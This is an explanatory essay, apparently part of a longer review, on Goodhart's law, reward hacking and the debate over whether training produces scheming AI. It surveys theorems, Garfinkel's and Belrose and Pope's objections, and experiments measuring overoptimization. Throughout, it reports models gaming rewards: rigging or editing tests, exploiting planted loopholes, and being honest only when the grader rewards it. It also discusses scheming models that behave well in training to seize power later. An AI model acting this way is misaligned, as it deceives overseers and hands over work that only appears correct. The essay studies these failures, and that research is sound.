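Limited resources alone can make a proxy's errors depend on quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Russell's remark about unconstrained variables. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for the same resources, but gives a robot a score that covers only some of them. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could raise the score by taking resources from it.

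Suppose the programming team again has 100 hours to spend, this time on passing tests and on security. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, and true value is the square root of the hours spent on tests plus the square root of the hours spent on security. Only the tests count towards the score.

| Hours on tests | Hours on security | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
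| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

As the team moves the first 40 hours from security to tests, both the score and the true value rise. After that, the score keeps rising but the true value falls, eventually below where it started.

The loss in this example is small because neglected security is worth zero at worst. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unlimited losses and has two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when returns diminish. Second, at least one feature left out of the score must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, then for any level of harm, full optimization causes more harm than that when the omitted feature's minimum value is low enough, regardless of which features are in the score or which method the robot uses.

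The model also assumes that more of a measured feature always raises the score and always uses up resources that the omitted features need. Neither has to be true, as the earlier example of readable code showed. The expected harm therefore depends on which features the designers left out, how bad those features can get, and whether they compete for resources with the measured ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to stop the robot from changing the omitted features, and the other is to let the person revise the score as circumstances change, as a manager might by starting to reward security after 50 hours. The second remedy works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

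### Can a proxy be unhackable?

A developer might hope to find a proxy that is safe to optimize to any degree. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if switching from one policy to another can never raise the proxy's expected value while lowering the expected true value. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If it earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms that earns more reward is worth less to the owner.

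That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time. The first scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. The second scores only 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective treats all policies as equal. Considering only policies that score near the top doesn't help. For any finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy exists.

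Language models choose their outputs at random, so the negative result suggests that practically every reward a company could use for one is hackable. But maximizing a hackable reward can still give a good result. The cleaning robot's reward for the attic and the bedroom is hackable, yet a robot that fully optimizes it cleans both rooms every time, and the owner gets at least 2 out of a possible 3. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition may be too strict. It counts every pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, including pairs that training would never encounter.

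### Is the harmful case the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the boldest use of these results. It argues that no trained model fully satisfies its training objective, because data, computing power and the network itself are all limited, and that no objective fully captures what its developers want. The model's behavior will therefore always differ from what they want, and for general-purpose AI the difference can grow in any of the many ways the objective doesn't rule out. The paper concludes that the harmful regime is "a plausible default" under continued optimization. Because nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins, it calls for a limit on how strongly developers optimize such systems.

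The first two steps are sound, but they show only that an error exists, while most of the theorems are about which errors do harm. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover particular families of distributions and that nobody can observe the tail of the real error. They argue that optimization avoids harm only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely. The results they build on don't support so strict a requirement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a goal limited to values between 0 and 1, which has no tail, and an exponential error. In that case, true value rises and then levels off, and further optimization doesn't change it.

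An error's tail isn't necessarily heavy just because we don't know its shape. Assuming that an unknown error is harmful repeats, in mathematical form, the mistake of treating a possible failure as an expected one. A training process that falls short of the best score also falls short of the extreme options that the theorems describe. And if nobody can locate the point where harm begins, a developer who stops training early can't know whether they stopped early enough.

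The paper's claim that the gap can grow in many directions is better supported. Together with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it gives a reason to expect errors that depend on quality, at least where an omitted feature competes with a measured one. Harm is plausible in those cases, but calling it the default would require showing that such cases are typical.

Critics of the classic risk arguments can fairly object that none of these theorems gives a probability of harm. Some describe what happens if the error has a certain form, and others show only that a bad policy or a bad pair of policies exists. If the errors are independent, even unlimited selection does no worse than a random draw. Anyone who predicts a disaster therefore needs to explain why disastrous options in particular would score too high on the proxy.

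A defender can answer that such an account doesn't require unusual conditions. In the example with noisy scores for bad options, the errors had light tails and averaged zero, and one option in 1,800 was rare enough for selection to do harm. The defender can also reject the common reassurance that a proxy has tracked the true objective well so far, because the proxy looked good under mild optimization in that example, in the recommender and in the 100 hours of programming. To find out whether a proxy stays good, a developer has to check the highest-scoring outputs against the true objective as optimization gets stronger.

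## Does training select for good behavior as strongly as for failure?

Developers check what they build and discard most of what they try. In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based an objection to the classic risk arguments on this fact.

### Aeroplanes with open windows

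Garfinkel was answering the argument that the advanced AIs people build will probably do harm because most possible designs would. On this view, most would because an advanced AI will pursue some set of goals very effectively, and for most sets of goals it would help to gather resources and to stop people from switching the system off. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

Garfinkel replied that each window of an aeroplane could be open or closed, and only one arrangement has them all closed. For an aeroplane with 100 windows, that is about one arrangement in 10^30, yet manufacturers produce it every time. Most possible cars have a steering wheel that the driver can't reach, but manufacturers don't build those cars. Human preferences are another example. There are far more ways for a chair to be in pieces than whole, so nearly all the ways someone could want the matter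 in a room arranged would involve tearing up the furniture. Yet evolution did not give people a desire to do that.

Garfinkel allowed that the share of designs with some property may have a little predictive power, but he thought it more important to ask whether the process that makes the artifact is "differentially attracted" to benign designs. He expected that AI development would be, partly because he expected gradual progress, with developers meeting mild versions of a problem before severe ones.

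Alexander Turner and colleagues later turned instrumental convergence into theorems about what "most" reward functions favor. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usefulness of power doesn't show that an agent will seek it whatever the consequences. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

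### The dust-minimizing robot

Garfinkel thinks engineers develop a system's goals and abilities together, unlike in many classic stories, where they first build a superintelligence and then have to give it the right goal before it is too late. In a thermostat, a strip of metal bends as it warms and cuts off the current. The strip makes the thermostat act as if it were trying to keep the temperature steady, and also makes it able to do so. In reinforcement learning, a system starts out acting more or less at random, and the rewards gradually give it both a direction and the skill to follow it.

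In his main example, a programmer rewards a simulated housecleaning robot for reducing the amount of dust. The robot learns to throw out dusty valuables and to rip open couch cushions to get at the dust inside. The programmer then tries to penalize throwing out the wrong things, but can't write code that separates rubbish from everything else. Nobody would sell this robot or keep training it until it became superintelligent.

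To get any further, the programmer needs a better way to convey what people want, such as having people rate the robot's behavior or letting it learn from a human cleaner. Without these alignment techniques, the cleaning robot won't be capable either. Garfinkel concludes that capability is less likely to outpace alignment than the classic stories suggest. By contrast, in Arbital's story of the AI that moves from heroin to cocaine, the AI keeps growing more capable no matter how badly the programmers' patches work.

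The argument is convincing for failures that make a product useless, but milder failures don't stop development. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or playing down problems with their work. People use these systems anyway because they are useful most of the time. A system's goals only have to be good enough for someone to want it, which is a lower standard than being safe to optimize further.

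### Systems that look right

Garfinkel conceded that there might be an "unhappy valley" in between, where alignment techniques work well enough to produce a plausible system but not a good one. His example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is a city-planning AI. Training it on a hand-written reward, or on a hundred well-planned cities to imitate, wouldn't produce a planner anyone would use. Better techniques might produce one that acts roughly as a human planner would but differs in ways nobody notices. The consequences of a city plan are much harder to judge than a torn cushion, and a bad plan may look fine for years.

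Suppose 90% of the systems a company trains are obviously bad, 5% are bad in ways its tests can't detect, and 5% are good. Testing removes the obviously bad ones, which raises the share of good systems from 5% to 50%. Repeating the same tests doesn't raise it further. And if evaluators slightly prefer systems with hidden faults, perhaps because they are more persuasive, the highest-rated of many systems will usually be one with hidden faults. Testing favors good systems until the obvious failures are gone, and after that it favors whatever looks best to the evaluators.

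Experiments have produced this gap between looking right and being right. In one described by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems given feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy was taught that its grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and was then given a task it couldn't finish without it. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it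 believed the grader rewarded.

A model like the late version can pass an honesty test whenever it believes the test rewards honesty, so passing wouldn't distinguish it from an honest model. The experiment doesn't show how often released models behave this way, because developers add safety training before release.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that checks before release can catch a model that merely games its training reward. But if developers can't reliably identify the bad models, the checks also favor models that are good at getting through them.

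### Why don't neural networks always overfit?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argued against the same style of reasoning by giving a case where its prediction is known to be false. They were criticizing a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can later gain power for its own ends.

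Carlsmith's report contains two versions of the argument. In the strict version, a model that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help with nearly all of them. Schemers would therefore outnumber non-schemers among high-scoring models, so training should produce a schemer, other things equal. The looser version, which Carlsmith calls "hazy" and finds more persuasive, doesn't rely on an exact count. According to this version, a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

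Belrose and Pope apply both versions to *overfitting*, in which a network gives the right answers on its training examples and fails on new ones. For example, a network learning to add two numbers of up to four digits faces 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. Training on 992 pairs settles the answers for those pairs and leaves the network free to give any answer to the rest. Of all the functions that fit the training examples, only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets even half of the other sums right. Networks do learn addition this way, although counting predicts that none ever will. Wider networks also usually do better on new examples, although counting predicts that they will do worse because they can represent more of the wrong functions.

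Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can fit their training data and still fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were usually close to those of networks that generalize well, yet ordinary training finds the networks that generalize.

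According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments assume that every possibility is equally likely unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This assumption works for dice because manufacturers make dice fair. In other cases, the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. The standard example is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if you randomly pick the chord's endpoints, 1/2 if you randomly pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if you randomly pick the chord's midpoint.

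In a May 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants applied the paradox to AI goals. A defender of counting argued that friendly goals are very unlikely under almost any reasonable way of drawing a goal at random. A critic answered that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The critic still thought that a count should carry some weight, but less the further its assumptions are from how developers train AI systems.

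Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. The overfitting example can't support so low a figure, because it removes one reason to expect schemers but gives no reason to rule them out. The essay's separate arguments about what networks tend to learn are brief.

### Counting something else

Carlsmith replied that he offered the hazy argument for people who know little about what training favors. Such people would have been right to take overfitting seriously until there was evidence against it. That evidence shows training favors some property that overfitting networks lack. To reassure anyone about schemers, a critic must identify the property and show that schemers lack it too. If the property is simplicity, schemers might have it, because their goals can be very simple.

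Other defenders count programs instead of functions. Suppose a program is 100 bits long, and one behavior uses only the first 20 bits while another uses the first 50. The unused bits can take any value, so 2^80 programs produce the first behavior and 2^50 produce the second. The simpler behavior has about a billion times as many programs. Counting programs therefore favors a simple rule like addition over a long list of arbitrary answers, so the overfitting example no longer refutes the counting argument. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". He thinks the corrected count still favors bad goals, because a program that takes its goal from whatever random bits are in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Another commenter asked what counting adds to the argument once behaviors are weighted by simplicity.

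In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured something similar in real networks. Starting from a trained network, they estimated how much of the space of possible parameters produces nearly the same behavior. A poisoned image classifier occupied a smaller region than a normal one, which fits the idea that training tends to find behaviors that occupy a lot of space. But they estimated the chance that randomly chosen parameters would produce a small trained language model, Pythia 31M, at about one in 10^360,000,000. Training can evidently reach very rare networks, so a behavior's rarity among random networks doesn't prevent training from producing it, whether the behavior is good or bad.

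The commenter who questioned Byrnes gave an example of training easily correcting a wrong goal. An agent in a video game learned to run to the right-hand end of each level instead of looking for the coin, because the coin was always there in training. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, although countless strange rules also fitted the new levels. Byrnes answered that this agent was far too simple to scheme, and that a system that understood its situation could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. He accepted that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out such scheming.

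A preference for simple rules can itself cause failures. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a network may learn a simple shortcut that works on most training examples, even if only the intended behavior would score perfectly. In that case, the failure comes from too little optimization, because a process that found the highest-scoring behavior would avoid it.

### What selection does to a rare behavior

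The argument from optimization holds only if the search finds the failure and the failure scores higher than good behavior on the developer's measure. It doesn't depend on training picking a system at random.

Suppose a failure earns slightly more reward than good behavior, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.1. If its odds start at one in a million, it becomes as likely as good behavior after 145 rounds. If they start at one in a trillion, it takes 290 rounds, so making the failure a million times rarer only doubles the training required. The same arithmetic applies if good behavior is the rare one and earns more. Training therefore favors whichever behavior earns more reward, and it selects for good behavior exactly as strongly as for failure.

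*Physics of RL* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a toy model of reasoning that aims at reward. This reasoning came to dominate once the training tasks were diverse enough, no matter how improbable it was at the start.

Mallen and Shlegeris consider both starting odds and selection. Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that cares only about correct code will fail them, and one that wants to pass every test will earn more. They conclude that when the reward is flawed, the motivations developers want are not the ones training favors most. The number of possible schemers is only one of several factors in the starting odds. They also expect real training to stop well short of the highest reward. Many current models probably finish training without certain reward hacks because they never happened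 to try them, so training could not reinforce them.

### Have the critics of counting refuted the optimization argument?

An example in Belrose and Pope's own essay suggests that strong selection can make failure the expected result. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the number of plans is very large, they expect the winner to be something like an instruction to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They argue that the system wouldn't scheme, for example by blackmailing the hospital administrator, because such a plan lacks the features that the classifier learned to associate with safety. But a hospital that never operates has still failed, and it fails because the selection is so strong. Belrose and Pope in effect grant the optimization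 argument here and dispute only how dangerous the selected failures will be.

The poisoned networks also support it. Ordinary training doesn't produce them, but Goldstein and colleagues produced them by changing the loss to reward failure on new examples.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens the risk arguments to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Yudkowsky does count possibilities, as Gyges says, for example when he appeals to the 2^1,000,000 minds that a million bits could describe. Evolution can produce working proteins because selection keeps what works and builds on it, rather than assembling proteins at random. But natural selection favors whatever spreads, whether or not it is good for anyone, so if selection can overcome enormous odds, it can also do so in favor of a failure.

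Thorstad accepts that some flawed rewards will escape detection but sees no good argument that the flaws will be catastrophic. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognize an immoral plan, but it is weak evidence about the effects of optimization, because nobody had trained the model to find faster cures or searched thousands of its answers for the one that promised the fastest cure.

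Garfinkel's objection threatens the optimization argument more, because developers choose the measure as well as the design. He told Lempel and colleagues that if people rate how well a system carries out spoken requests, they will presumably reward common-sense readings and not absurdly literal ones. A system that made people smile by paralysing their faces, as in Bostrom's example, would get terrible ratings, and more training would make that behavior rarer. The objection doesn't cover failures that raters can't see, or measures that no person checks.

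Some failures score higher in training than good behavior does. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls specification gaming "very common and hard to avoid" and infers that training will probably reward some misaligned goal. For *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), researchers tested this directly by training language models in four environments with built-in loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Because the researchers put the loopholes there, the experiment doesn't show how many an ordinary training environment contains.

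## How does failure grow as trained models are optimized harder?

Researchers can test the optimization argument by optimizing a model against a proxy, increasing the optimization strength in steps, and measuring the true objective at each step. If strong optimization turns a rare failure into the usual result, the true objective should eventually fall while the proxy score keeps rising. The first systematic measurements of this kind date from 2022.

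### The first measured curves

Drawing such a curve with human judges takes a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true objective. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

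With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the score rises at the start, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000. It still fit, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to results they had already seen.

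For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or about 150 draws. Taking 400 times as many draws loses a third of the gain, and it takes 24 million draws to lose all of it.

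Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because a model can change in ways that are unrelated to the reward. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

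Proxies gave better results when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy was hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it was better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also about the same. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable model automatically exploits a proxy more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, a result they thought might depend on their training settings.

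They also worked out what should happen if developers collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy during reinforcement learning. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and the coefficients stay the same, then

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Under this formula, the peak is four times as far out with four stages as with one. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expected it to fail for large k.

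The main weakness of the experiment is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. If people prefer answers that only look right, a gold model trained on their choices will also score those answers highly, so the measured decline leaves out this source of overoptimization.

### Other methods and more data

Developers can also train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model for it to exploit. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three such methods still lead to overoptimization. It used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

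Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. Models that were allowed to move far often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports the rise and fall more than any exact equation. The usual training statistics showed little relation to the quality of the summaries, so a developer who watched only those statistics would not have noticed the decline.

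Larger models overoptimized less. The smallest began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. This seems to conflict with Gao's finding that the policy's size made little difference. The results may differ because these methods use a single network as both the policy and the proxy, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the proxy, and larger proxies helped in Gao's experiment too. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models relied more on the length of a summary, a crude sign of quality that stops working when a model optimizes for it too strongly.

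How much optimization can a proxy support, given the data behind it? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer for a simplified case in which the true values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best possible gain is at most roughly

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't point to anything better than the best of those. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%.

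To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, though for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted nearly as well. For each proxy they picked the number of answers, n, that gave the highest gold score, so the fitted law describes the height of the peak and not the fall beyond it. In their mathematical model, optimizing a well-built proxy after K exceeds what the data can support brings no further gain but causes no fall. A fall therefore requires a proxy with harmful errors, such as errors that depend on an answer's quality.

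### Test-rigging before and after reinforcement learning

A gold score combines many small differences in quality. In programming tasks, researchers can instead count how often a model cheats. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) makes this count exact with a task in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model writes the expression in one file and a second file tests it, but the model can edit both. The proxy is whether the test passes. The true objective, which plays no part in training, is whether the expression solves the original problem. A hack is an answer that passes the test without solving the problem.

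Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight openly available models with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a common preliminary step, training models to imitate a stronger model's answers. They used 15,599 answers by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without being asked to. After imitating these answers, several models that had not learned to hack in the first experiment began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually hacked 96% of the time.

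The researchers then removed the hacks from the imitation data and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same loophole, reward and amount of training. The resulting model hardly hacked at all, and it solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any version they tried. This fits the condition that a failure must be common enough to turn up in the search. It also shows that full access to a loophole isn't enough to make hacking the expected result.

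The habit spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, and showed them some of the tests. A second AI model checked the solutions for cheating, such as copying the expected answers into the program. Among the solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, 4% cheated before any of this training and 41% after it. That rise combines the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning clearly increased the cheating.

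*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. An agent moves around a grid and earns a visible reward. Some puzzles also have a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Before training, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did badly on both measures, without the gap between them that appeared later.

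In one puzzle, a boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near zero, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. In another puzzle, taking a shortcut lowers the agent's visible reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 points of visible reward and 25 of hidden score.

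Training on the proxy produced these gaps, as expected from the optimization argument. But the boat race is a poor example of strong search finding an extreme solution. A much larger model without this training completed laps and earned about 24 points of visible reward, so the back-and-forth trick has no advantage over the intended behavior. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the trick to a lack of exploration, because the models found something that earned reward early on and never tried a full lap. Encouraging them to explore didn't help. In the supervisor puzzle, the shortcut does earn more visible reward than the intended behavior, but the larger models' hidden scores also rose during training, though less than their visible scores.

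### Hard tasks make cheating pay

A hack only has to outscore the other answers the model produces, so it has a clear advantage when most of those are wrong and little or none when most are correct.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five models three puzzles and planted two ways to cheat in each, a file containing the solution and a bug in the game's code. They made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, and the Tower of Hanoi by raising the number of disks from three to seven. For most models and puzzles, cheating became more common as the puzzle got harder. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

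Roth and colleagues also varied how hard it was to find the solution file in Wordle. Cheating fell as they hid the file better. Two of the models read the file every time when the instructions said where it was, and never when they had to look for it. Both results fit the conditions for selection, but the experiment did not vary optimization strength, since nobody trained the models on these puzzles. Some of the counted cases may be innocent, because just opening the solution file counted as cheating, even though the basic instructions didn't forbid it.

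*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports the same thing during reinforcement learning. The models in its experiments switched from hacking to honest solutions, then later went back to hacking. On an easier set of problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct never went back, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still did. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could influence each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

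A model that becomes good at a task has less to gain from cheating at it. But if the developer moves on to harder problems, honest success becomes rare again. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that presenting programming problems in order from easy to hard made hacking worse.

### Larger models and better rewards

The clearest case of hacking falling with scale comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favored refusing. A separate, much larger model judged which answers were hacks, such as refusals of harmless questions. After training with this reward, the hacking rate fell from 42.6% for the model with 2 billion parameters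 to 33.2% with 4 billion, 19.1% with 8 billion and 18.3% with 32 billion.

With the crude reward, even the largest model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. A better reward, which also checked answers against reference answers, raised average quality at all four sizes and cut the largest model's hacking rate to 11.9%. But a more elaborate reward didn't always help. Yao and colleagues added a keyword check for whether the answer mentioned what was in the image, which a model can pass by inserting the right words, and the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%.

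This experiment shows that a more capable model can hack less under the same reward, but not that optimizing a given model harder is safe. As training with the crude reward went on, the smallest model's reward rose steadily while the quality of its answers fell. Yao and colleagues also looked at the answers that earned more reward than the same model's answers before reinforcement learning. With the crude reward, hacks were more common among these than among all answers for both the smallest and the largest model. Training was therefore adding failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

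### Gradual decline or sudden change?

Gao's curves fall gently. In the worked example, a developer who takes 1,000 draws instead of 150 loses 5% of the gain, and one who regularly checked against the true objective would notice the decline long before the gain was gone. The curves support the mechanism behind the optimization argument, that selecting on a proxy eventually makes the true result worse, but not the prediction of a sudden catastrophe. The loss grows without limit if we extend the best-of-n formula far enough, but the measurements stop at about 10 nats. Reaching 20 nats by best-of-n sampling would take more than a billion draws per question.

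But a smooth average doesn't rule out rare disasters. If the average score falls by 0.1, every answer may be worse by 0.1, or one answer in 1,000 may be worse by 100. The fitted laws describe only the average, so a developer also has to look at the worst answers to tell these cases apart.

Hacking rates can rise much faster than gold scores fall, as they did in *Countdown-Code*. Such a rise doesn't require a sudden change in the model. In the earlier example, a failure's odds start at one in a million and grow by a tenth each round. The failure makes up less than 1% of answers for the first 97 rounds, so a developer who reads a few dozen answers will probably not see it. Over the next 96 rounds, its share rises from 1% to 99%.

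Real training is less regular than this. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with loopholes and noted when hacks first made up half of a model's attempts. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point than models that hacked less. Models reached it sooner when they made more attempts at each problem, as one would expect if a model has to find the hack by chance before training can reinforce it.

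Deng and colleagues could still predict fairly well when hacking would take over. They built a simulator that tracks how often a model solves, hacks or fails each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacking would take over in a model with 4 billion. The typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. They also used the simulator to choose a better order for the problems, which let training run almost twice as long before hacking took over. The researchers knew about all of these loopholes and could detect them. Because the simulator learns from recorded hacks, it can't predict kinds of hacking that nobody has recorded.

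A jump that comes with greater capability would be more worrying, because tests on weaker models would not reveal it. Gao and colleagues point to experiments from earlier in 2022 that found such jumps in some reinforcement learning environments. The experimenters varied the agents' network size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, once capability passed a certain level, the agents behaved differently and the true reward dropped sharply.

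The 2026 experiments on language models contain no clear example of such a threshold. In Yao's experiment, larger models hacked less, and in the boat race, models of every size made the same mistake. *Countdown-Code* comes closest. After imitating the same data, most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters hacked heavily, while those with 3 or 4 billion stayed below 20%. But when hacks made up 5% or more of the imitation data, one of the 3-billion-parameter models reached about 80%, so the limit did not depend on size alone.

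These experiments cover a narrow range of abilities, and Gao and colleagues warned against extending their curves too far. Their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and the researchers thought a model able to do so might depart from the smooth trend altogether.

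## What do recorded cases of specification gaming show?

In most of these experiments, the researchers built the loophole themselves or knew about it in advance. Recorded cases come from systems that people built for other purposes, so they show whether developers leave loopholes by accident and whether their models find them.

### The classic catalogue

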